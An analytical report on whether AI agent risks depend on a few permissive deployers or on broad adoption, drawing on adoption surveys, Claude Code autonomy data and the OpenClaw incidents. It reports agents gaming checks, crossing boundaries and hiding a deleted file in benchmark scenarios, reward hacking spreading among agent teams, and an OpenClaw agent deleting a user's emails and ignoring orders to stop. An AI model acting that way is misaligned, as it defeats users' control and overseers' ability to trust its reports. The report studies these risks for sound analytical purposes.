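# Which AI agent risks depend on wide adoption and which on a few permissive users

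## AI agents, deployers and the two ways their risks add up

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. Some harms from agents could begin once a handful of people run capable agents with wide permissions and little supervision, while others require a large part of the economy to rely on agents. This difference matters when judging how near a danger is. Surveys usually measure typical-firm adoption, meaning how far ordinary businesses use AI, which is a poor guide to harms that a few hundred enthusiasts could set off.

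A risk is tail-driven if its first occurrence depends on the few most permissive deployers and hardly at all on the typical firm. It is adoption-driven if it stays small until aggregate adoption, the reliance of the whole economy on agents, is large. Many risks are mixed. One deployer or attacker can start the harm, but its size depends on how many others are exposed to it. For any one risk, the first event, the total loss and the worst single loss can each have a different driver. For example, a hobbyist may cause the first accident of its type, while ordinary firms cause most of the damage because there are so many of them.

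### Deployers and permissiveness

The difference between agents and other AI systems is one of degree. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues consider a system more of an agent the harder its goals, the more complex its surroundings, the better it adapts to surprises and the less a human has to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, set out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They conclude that risks to people grow with the control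 a user cedes. This is an argument about how harm could arise, based on a review of products and earlier research rather than a count of accidents.

The deployer is the person or organisation that starts an agent and decides what it may access and do. It may be a hobbyist, a firm, a criminal or an AI laboratory. Shavit and colleagues divide this role between a "system deployer", who builds a product around a model and connects it to tools, and a "user", who gives the product a task. The division matters less when asking who can start a harm, because either party can give an agent more access, and a hobbyist who assembles an agent at home is both.

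A permissive deployer gives an agent unusually wide access, little supervision or weak safeguards by the standards of the time. Access covers the files, accounts and networks that the agent can touch. Safeguards include a sealed-off environment (a sandbox), a second AI system that checks the agent's actions, and a reliable way to shut the agent down. These safeguards cost money. Shavit and colleagues note that checking all of an agent's output with the same model can double the running cost, which tempts competing firms to check less. A deployer can also be permissive in its choice of model, because models differ in how readily they refuse harmful instructions, and no provider monitors a downloaded model that runs on private hardware.

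Supervision is hard to measure because a deployer who approves every action may not be reading them, while one who approves nothing in advance may still be watching closely. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each command or change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these prompts: a sandbox, which is safe but laborious to maintain, and a setting that removes them all, which is unsafe in most situations. But the prompts protected users less than one might expect. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and an automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in that result. Still, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as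 users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes company usage data that also suggests fewer approvals need not mean less supervision. Experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often.

Anthropic's change of default also shows that what counts as permissive changes over time. Letting an agent work without step-by-step approval was once a sign of an adventurous user, and it is now the default for many customers. The best-known products also don't necessarily show what the most permissive deployers are doing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the autonomy, control and safety features of 30 agents, chosen largely because they are widely used. That sample suits studying aggregate adoption, but it may miss obscure agents used by reckless deployers.

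### Six risks

Six kinds of harm recur in discussions of agents:

- In an accident, an agent causes damage that its deployer did not intend, for instance by deleting the wrong files.
- In misuse, a person directs an agent to do harm, such as fraud or a break-in to a computer network.
- An uncontrolled agent acts outside the limits its deployer set, and the deployer does not promptly notice or stop it.
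- In a correlated failure, many deployers fail at the same time because they share a model, provider or component.
- Economic dependence is a state in which withdrawing agents would stop important work for longer than the economy can easily bear.
- Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces the people on whom those systems depended.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) provides a rough test for sorting them by separating "structural" risks from accidents and misuse. An accident or misuse would usually have been much less likely if a single engineer or criminal had acted differently, whereas changing one actor's behaviour barely reduces a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever set the snow moving.

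The test separates the two kinds of risk less cleanly than it seems to, as one of their own cases shows. A self-driving Uber car killed a person in early 2018. Its sensors had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off because they feared that jerky stops would make the car look worse than its rivals. One team's choice caused the death, but competition had pushed the team towards it, so pressure across a whole market can make a few deployers permissive.

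### How individual choices combine

Economists have studied how separate choices combine into one outcome for everybody. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer published a paper on public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they contributed. Earlier economists treated the amount of a public good as the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its least generous member provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its most generous member provides, as when many laboratories seek a cure and only one needs to succeed.

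Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems, where the chance that a system works depends on the sum, minimum or maximum of its maintainers' efforts. A city wall follows the minimum, or weakest-link, rule because attackers come over at its lowest point. Under this rule, the person with the least to gain from reliability, relative to the cost of effort, sets the level of effort for everyone, and nobody has a reason to exceed it. Varian also showed that when people's costs of effort vary, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable as members join, whereas a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because each newcomer may make less effort than anyone already there.

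Hirshleifer's theory implies that people shirk least under the weakest-link rule, because each can see that shirking ruins the result for everyone, including the shirker. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this when they had people play such games. The finding carries over poorly to AI, because the careless party often escapes most of the loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, describes the problem among AI developers, where a company that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone while society at large gets the benefit.

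When every deployer's agents add a little harm, as with routine bookkeeping errors, the total across deployers matters. When the least careful deployer can do the damage alone, the most extreme choice matters. Harm from agents could also have a threshold, which is not among Hirshleifer's rules. In that case, no harm occurs until enough deployers have made the same choice, and then a great deal occurs.

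*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, draws a similar contrast between technologies that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to use one, but among billions of people a few would, and they would be enough to cause that devastation. Global warming, by contrast, arises because ordinary motives lead very many people to drive cars or fell trees, and it would be no problem if only a small fraction did. Bostrom also imagines a worse version with a threshold, in which greenhouse gases build up for years with little visible effect before temperatures shoot up, so the quiet period is no evidence of safety.

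Most real cases lie between the pure rules. Cornes (2007) treated Hirshleifer's weakest link and best shot as the ends of a range that also includes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases. In these cases, the lowest or highest contribution, respectively, matters most, but the others still matter somewhat. Mixed risks from agents also fall between the two ends.

### The unilateralist's curse

Where one actor is enough to cause harm, the risk grows with the number of people able to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this holds even when everyone means well. Suppose that several people could each take a step that would affect everyone, and that each will take it only if it seems to do more good than harm. Each estimate contains some error. If the step is actually harmful, most of them will see that and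 hold back, but whether it happens depends on the person with the most optimistic estimate. The more people can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one misjudges badly enough to go ahead.

In their model, the true value of the step is V, a negative number, and each person sees V plus a random error. Let p be the chance that one person wrongly judges the value to be positive. Among N people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and V is −1, one person acting alone errs about 16% of the time. The chance of a mistaken step rises to about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. To correct for the effect, each person has to require a higher estimate before acting, and the threshold rises with the size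 of the group. In one version of the model, where steps are equally likely to be good or bad, each member of a pair should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

The paper's clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The case is also a good example of a mixed risk, because one man started the plague but its size depended on how much farmland was open to the rabbits.

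*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, argues that acting without society's consent has on balance done good. They had partly conceded this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They suggest that people in the past may have been far too deferential, so the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. Even if so, the chance that someone acts wrongly still rises with the number of people able to act. Firms that deploy agents also seem to have little of the timidity that would offset this. Shavit and colleagues expect competitors to rush untested agents into use, because an agent that succeeds on average can still fail in rare but important cases that a hurried firm overlooks.

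### A worked example

The same formula gives the chance of at least one serious event among many permissive deployers. Let p now be the chance that one such deployer causes a serious event within a year, and n the number of such deployers. Each avoids an event with probability 1 − p. If their luck is independent, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n, so that

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

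Suppose an economy has a million firms, of which 1,000 are permissive and each have a 0.2% yearly chance of a serious event. The other 999,000 are so cautious that their chance is negligible. The probability of at least one event in a year is then about 86%. Doubling the number of permissive firms to 2,000 raises it to about 98%, while doubling the number of cautious firms leaves it unchanged.

Whether a cautious firm's risk is negligible depends on how many cautious firms there are. Here they outnumber permissive firms by 999 to 1. If each cautious firm's yearly chance of causing an event were two in a million, a thousand times lower than a permissive firm's, the two groups would cause about the same number of events, and doubling the number of cautious firms would raise the total by about half. A risk is tail-driven only if permissive firms together cause more events than ordinary ones.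 Wide adoption may still increase such a risk, because the two groups may grow together. If one firm in a thousand is always permissive, doubling the number of firms also doubles the number of permissive ones.

If a harm is zero until half of all firms rely on agents, it stays zero even if the 1,000 permissive firms double in number or multiply a hundredfold. It begins only when the 500,000th firm comes to rely on agents, however careful that firm is. Counting firms is a crude way to measure aggregate adoption, which can also be weighted by employment, output or how critical a function is. If the payment system relied on agents, an economy might reach its threshold long before half of its firms relied on them.

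### Whether a minority is enough for catastrophe

The AI Safety Fundamentals team at BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, argues that a catastrophe might require only a minority of the relevant decision-makers to choose badly, perhaps just a single actor with good intentions. The team reports that some researchers think humanity could permanently lose power if one organisation deploys a highly capable AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or if many businesses, though still a small portion of the total, deploy somewhat capable ones.

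A minority could act because its members misjudge the danger, expect the winner of a race to take everything, get the whole benefit of haste while bearing a fraction of the risk, or believe that somebody worse will otherwise go first. The number of developers able to act can also grow quickly. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, the Chinese company Huawei released one of similar size, and within another half-year roughly six developers had done so.

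The argument that this could happen is hard to fault, but it gives no probability. It depends on a single system, or a modest number of them, being able to do irreversible damage before anyone else can respond. The two routes to disaster also imply, though the team did not spell it out, that fewer deployers are needed as the systems become more capable. A danger that requires thousands of careless businesses in one year might require only one a few years later, so a risk can move from adoption-driven to tail-driven even if the number of firms using AI stays the same.

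### First loss, total loss and worst loss

In the worked example, permissive firms cause the first serious event, but they need not cause most of the damage. Suppose that each serious event costs $10 million and that each cautious firm loses an average of $100 a year to small mistakes by its agents. The permissive firms cause an average of two events a year, or $20 million in losses. The cautious firms together lose about $100 million, five times as much, through mistakes too small to make the news. The number of permissive firms is therefore useful for estimating when the first serious event will happen, but estimating total yearly losses requires looking mainly at the cautious firms.

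A few permissive users matter more again if a single event can be very large. Bostrom observed that a technology endangers civilisation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. With the home-made bombs, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city, so total destruction depends on how many people act. With an engineered pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, one small group determines the first loss, the total loss and the worst loss.

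The worst loss also depends on whether deployers fail separately or at the same time. Suppose all 1,000 permissive firms run the same model with the same hidden flaw, so that in any year either all of them have a serious event or none does. Each firm's yearly chance is still 0.2%, and the long-run average is still two events a year. But the chance of any event in a given year drops from 86% to 0.2%, and when events do occur, all 1,000 firms have one in the same year. If the firms were independent, the chance of even eight events in one year would be roughly one in a thousand. Sharing a model therefore tends to delay the first loss and enlarge the worst one, so a long period without events is weak evidence of safety.

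A thousand failures at once can also do far more harm than a thousand failures spread over time. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails in 1% of cases and which keeps a few staff to handle those. If every copy fails on the same day, lending stops. Employees who worried about this would struggle to justify paying for more staff beforehand, because there would be no sign of the need in day-to-day business. Researchers have studied the problem little so far. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

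## How far typical firms and the most permissive users differ in 2026

In 2026, the most permissive deployers use agents very differently from the average firm, so it matters which of the two drives a risk. About a quarter of US businesses report using AI in the previous two weeks, while a typical firm in the top 1% by AI spending pays around $10,000 per employee each month. However, few of the available figures are specific to agents, and none measures permissiveness directly. Researchers have to infer it from how much people spend, how long they leave an agent running, how often they waive approval and which model they choose.

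### Typical firms

The broadest measure of typical-firm adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of 1.2 million businesses and surveys a different 200,000 of them every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, which together cover the full sample. Of firms with 250 or more employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.5% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the rate varied little with size, from 21.1% to 23.8%.

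The share of businesses using AI rose steadily from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported a rate of 37% for the largest firms in May.

The Bureau has changed its question twice. It asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about "any of its business functions". A firm that used AI only to draft emails could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The old series had reached about 10% when it ended, according to TechInformed, so the wider wording immediately raised the reported rate by about seven points, and the two series are not directly comparable.

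The second change came with the survey sent out on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. A shop owner who uses an ordinary chatbot might hesitate to report using "super intelligence", but the new name has hardly changed the result so far, with 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two surveys to use it.

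Other measures of adoption are much higher. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, tracks the share of its customers that pay for an AI product in a given month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), put that share at 56.8% for October. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on a worldwide survey for the consultancy McKinsey, reports that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one function.

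These figures can all be right because they describe different groups of businesses, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*. The Census figure represents all US employers, most of which are small. Ramp's index covers about 85,000 businesses that chose Ramp's software. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 individuals in 97 countries about their employers, and 36% of them work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's index as evidence that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but the figure holds only for Ramp's customers.

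The measures also define adoption differently. The Census survey counts a business that last used AI three weeks ago as a non-user, while Ramp counts a business with a subscription as an adopter even if nobody uses it. But Ramp's index omits free tools, purchases through other channels and, as the St. Louis Fed notes, AI features built into other software. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares several such measures. According to TechInformed, its explanations for the spread in results include respondents' incomplete knowledge of their own firms and a possible wish to give the answer that sounds best.

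All of these figures are for AI in general. The Census question lists "virtual agents" as one example of AI, but a firm that uses AI only to forecast sales would also answer yes. The best 2026 figures on agents alone come from the McKinsey survey, in which 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents reported scaling coding agents.

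Respondents largely decided for themselves what counted as an agent and what counted as scaling. The share of ordinary US firms that rely on agents is probably well below 22%, since only about a quarter report using AI of any kind. A firm can also scale agents while keeping their permissions narrow, so the McKinsey figure is evidence of how widely firms use agents but not of how much they allow agents to do.

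### Counting firms, workers or money

Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank, which understates adoption when large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. On these figures, firms that used AI had, on average, about twice as many employees as firms that didn't. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

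The gap between adoption by number of firms and adoption by employment can be far larger than this. An economy might have 1,000 firms of ten workers each and ten firms of 1,000 workers each. If only the ten large firms use AI, adoption is about 1% by number of firms and 50% by employment. If ten of the small firms use it instead, adoption is still about 1% by number of firms but 0.5% by employment.

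Weighting by employment can overstate how many workers depend on AI, because it counts everyone at a 1,000-person firm even if only one department uses it. In the working paper, 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The share of workers whose own jobs depend on AI is therefore probably lower than 32%.

Spending is even more concentrated. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. AI adoption measured by spending therefore mainly reflects a small group of fairly similar companies.

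The right way to weight firms depends on the harm. A reckless firm of three people can cause a first accident as easily as one of 3,000. But weighting by employment or output is a better guide to how much disruption would follow if agents stopped working. No commonly used statistical series weights firms by how critical their work is.

### The heaviest spenders

In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200, about 625 times as much as the median firm. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that in July the top 1% also spent more than 600 times as much as the typical company. Over those three months, spending rose by 38% at the top and by at least 32% at the median firm, so the ratio hardly changed, but the difference grew by nearly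 $2,800 per employee. Use grew faster than spending because prices were falling. The average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for, fell by 21% in the latest month alone.

A firm that spends heavily on AI may still supervise it closely. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked in Ramp's records for agents that work around the clock. If such agents did all the work, Sunday would account for about 14% (one-seventh) of the week's tokens. Sunday's actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

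That seems right for most use, and it counts against the idea that unsupervised agents have already taken over at the biggest spenders, since these firms dominate any total. But the test is loose. If employees used no AI on Sundays, agents running evenly through the week could still account for up to 44% of all tokens. An unsupervised agent that answers customers' messages would also do little on Sundays if few customers wrote in. And a few hundred firms with modest budgets could run agents day and night without visibly changing the total.

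### How long users let an agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a closer view of the most permissive users by measuring how long each turn lasts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

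The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. The researchers infer that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. They also conclude that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, the most permissive users could give agents more autonomy without waiting for a more capable model.

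After mid-January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length fell to about 42 minutes. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the mix of users and tasks changed as newcomers joined and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. According to Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, the figure rebounded once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. For risks that depend on a few permissive users, the number of long runs matters more than their share of the total, and that number may have risen even during the dip. If the number of turns doubled along with the number of users, about twice as many turns lasted longer than 42 minutes in February as had lasted longer than 45 minutes in early January.

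People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures predate Anthropic's switch to an automatic default, so users who waived approval had chosen to do so.

Anthropic later examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, running up to April 2026. By then, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. By comparison, the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

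The February study also covered agents that Anthropic's customers had built for themselves. The researchers had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. The true rate of human involvement may be lower, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. The measured rate was 87% for calls on the simplest tasks and 67% for those on the most complex. About 0.8% of all calls, or roughly 8,000, seemed irreversible, though most of these may have been as minor as an email to a customer.

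The study is limited as evidence about permissive deployers. It covers a single provider, and its figures on turn length and approval come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for programming, where tests catch many mistakes. The percentiles describe turns, not people, so a few enthusiasts may account for most of the long turns. The length of a turn also does not measure its danger, since an agent that spends an hour running tests in a sandbox can do less harm than one that deletes a customer database in ten seconds. Anthropic also excluded any cluster of tasks that too few customers performed, and a risk that depends on a few permissive users would probably start with such rare uses.

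### How an average can stand still while the extreme moves

As a product grows, the average time its users let an agent run alone tends to stay stable, because cautious new users keep joining. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users let an agent run for one minute at a time and ten enthusiasts let it run for 25 minutes. The median run is one minute and the mean is 1.24 minutes. Over the next few months, another 1,000 ordinary users join and the ten enthusiasts increase their runs to 45 minutes. The median is still one minute and the mean has fallen slightly to 1.22 minutes, even though the most permissive users now leave the agent alone for nearly twice as long.

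Averages can also overstate change among the most permissive users. The Census adoption rate rose by more than seven percentage points in under a year, but it would have risen as much if those users had changed nothing and every new adopter had only started using a chatbot for marketing copy.

### Choice of model

Some models break rules far more often than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it satisfies the check on a task without properly doing what the user wanted, or if it crosses a boundary to get the task done. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant.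 In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If runs are independent, a user could give GPT-6.2 Astra about 86 tasks before the chance of at least one cheat reached 50%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash would exceed that chance on the first task. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from the same company also differed widely. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, had some of the highest cheating rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

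The tasks were mundane, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to dangerous ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that these models would also cause trouble where more is at stake. InternetUA cites some support for this argument from an Anthropic experiment in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

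Cheating rates also depend on the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, the rate for OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Gray Swan's figures are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will cheat at a particular firm.

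How a deployer sets up agents can matter as much as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% also cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A deployer who picks a well-behaved model but runs a large team of agents with a shared record may therefore see far more cheating than the model's score would suggest.

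A hobbyist might also combine these choices by running a downloaded open-weight model on a home computer, giving it full access to the machine and requiring no approval step. No current figure would include this person, because the Census Bureau surveys only businesses with employees, Ramp records only its own customers' payments, and Anthropic sees only the use of its own models.

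## Accidents and attacks among users of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Tens of thousands of copies appeared online in the last week of January 2026, and many of their owners gave the agent wide access with little supervision. By the end of February, one user had suffered a widely reported accident, and attackers had uploaded many password-stealing programs to OpenClaw's add-on marketplace. The accident required only one permissive user, but the attack also depended on many people installing add-ons from the same place, which makes it a mixed risk.

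### What OpenClaw could reach and who ran it

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built OpenClaw as a weekend project. It first became popular as Clawdbot. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw three days later. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by Cruz for the security company Bitsight, describes how little work the setup takes. A user installs the software on an old laptop or a rented server and connects it to a language model. It is little more than a chatbot until the user links it to email, a code repository, a web browser or the lights at home, and then it can act through each of them. It can also read and write files and run commands on the machine that hosts it.

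OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 assumes that each installation has one trusted owner. By default, the agent runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. The developers call this a deliberate convenience, not a flaw, but concede that no setup is perfectly secure. New users of Claude Code waived approval in only about a fifth of sessions, so someone who accepted OpenClaw's defaults was permissive by the standards of the time, perhaps without realising it.

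The network defaults were stricter. On an ordinary computer, the agent accepted connections only from that computer, so an owner who wanted to reach its control page from elsewhere had to loosen a setting or find a way around it. Cruz found that many owners did this, because a VPN, which is safer, takes more effort. Versions released before the final name change could run without a password, while later ones required a password but accepted a single letter. By August, OpenClaw's *Security* page described the defaults as conservative, but the prepackaged copies often used on servers still accepted outside connections.

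Steinberger warned that most non-technical people should not install the software. Many installed it anyway, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a growing group of students and office workers among them. Cruz also matched exposed copies to the organisations that owned their internet addresses. Technology companies owned the most, largely because they include hosting firms that rent out cheap servers, but some addresses belonged to healthcare, finance, insurance and government organisations. An address alone doesn't show whether a hospital had approved the agent or one employee was trying it out.

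### Why the counts of exposed instances differ

An exposed instance is a running copy of OpenClaw whose control page can be found from the public internet. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the number of exposed instances rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. Censys searched for control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". Cruz's scans had already found pages under the name OpenClaw on 30 January, so Censys may have missed the newest copies.

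Cruz counted more than 30,000 instances between 27 January and 8 February. This cumulative total includes copies that their owners had already switched off, and covers only the software's default port (the numbered channel on which it listens). A third company, SecurityScorecard, found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact figure as 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been 29% lower.

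SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000 before the end of February. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, then found 63,070 live instances in Censys data for 31 March and inferred that exposure had fallen by about 53% as owners responded to warnings. Some of that fall could come from differences between the two companies' methods. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites more than 500,000 instances for late March, about eight times the Censys figure. This disagreement makes it hard to tell whether exposure rose or fell that spring.

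Some of the difference may come from how the scanners recognise the software. CyberDesserts notes that a tool that looks for several technical traces of OpenClaw can find up to 1,000 times as many copies as one that detects only copies broadcasting the software's name. The scans also covered different parts of the world at different times. By the end of March, about half of the instances in the Censys data were on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. China had restricted the software at state enterprises and government agencies on 11 March, but the restrictions did not apply to most of the start-ups and hobbyists who rent such servers.

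All of these counts are too narrow to measure permissive deployers, because they leave out anyone who gave the agent full control of a computer but kept its control page private. An owner who closes the port is no longer counted, even though the agent can still access the same files and accounts.

### Exposure and confirmed harm

Most of the instances that Censys could reach required a secret token to let a visitor in. SecurityScorecard judged 35.4% of instances vulnerable to an attack that would let an outsider run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the same research put the share at 63%, so the estimate depended heavily on the date or the definition. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the first 40,214 instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches, but this does not establish that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

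Attackers were looking for OpenClaw installations. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. According to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were scanning that port on 31 March, and 3,282 of them had been classified as malicious. Other software also uses the port, so not all of them were looking for OpenClaw.

MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems, separated the methods that attackers had used, in OpenClaw or elsewhere, from those that researchers had only demonstrated. On 9 February it listed most methods as only demonstrated, including stealing passwords from exposed agents and destroying data. The exceptions were supply-chain attacks, such as poisoned add-ons, and stealing data through an agent's own tools.

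Lists of incidents often blur this distinction. *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, an AI-generated summary on an OECD monitoring site, reports "active exploitation" and breaches in several countries. It bases this partly on researchers' demonstrations and gives no number of victims. The number of people who lost something because their instance was exposed is therefore unknown, but probably far smaller than any of the counts above.

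### Accidents without an attacker

The best-documented OpenClaw accident happened to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February, Yue let it work on a real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting emails without confirmation and continued when Yue messaged it from a phone to stop. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

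Yue said that the agent had lost the instruction during "compaction", according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, and here the summary left out the instruction to ask first. Screenshots reproduced by Willison (2026) show the agent preparing to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete them. Yue's description of watching the agent race through the inbox suggests that at least some were deleted.

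The accident was possible because the agent had permission to delete mail and the only restraint was an instruction in its conversation. OpenClaw's documentation from May describes a setting that holds back commands until the owner approves them, which does not depend on the model's memory. The accident did not depend on wide adoption, since it could have happened if Yue had been the only user. Yue, the permissive deployer, was an expert who had tested the agent first.

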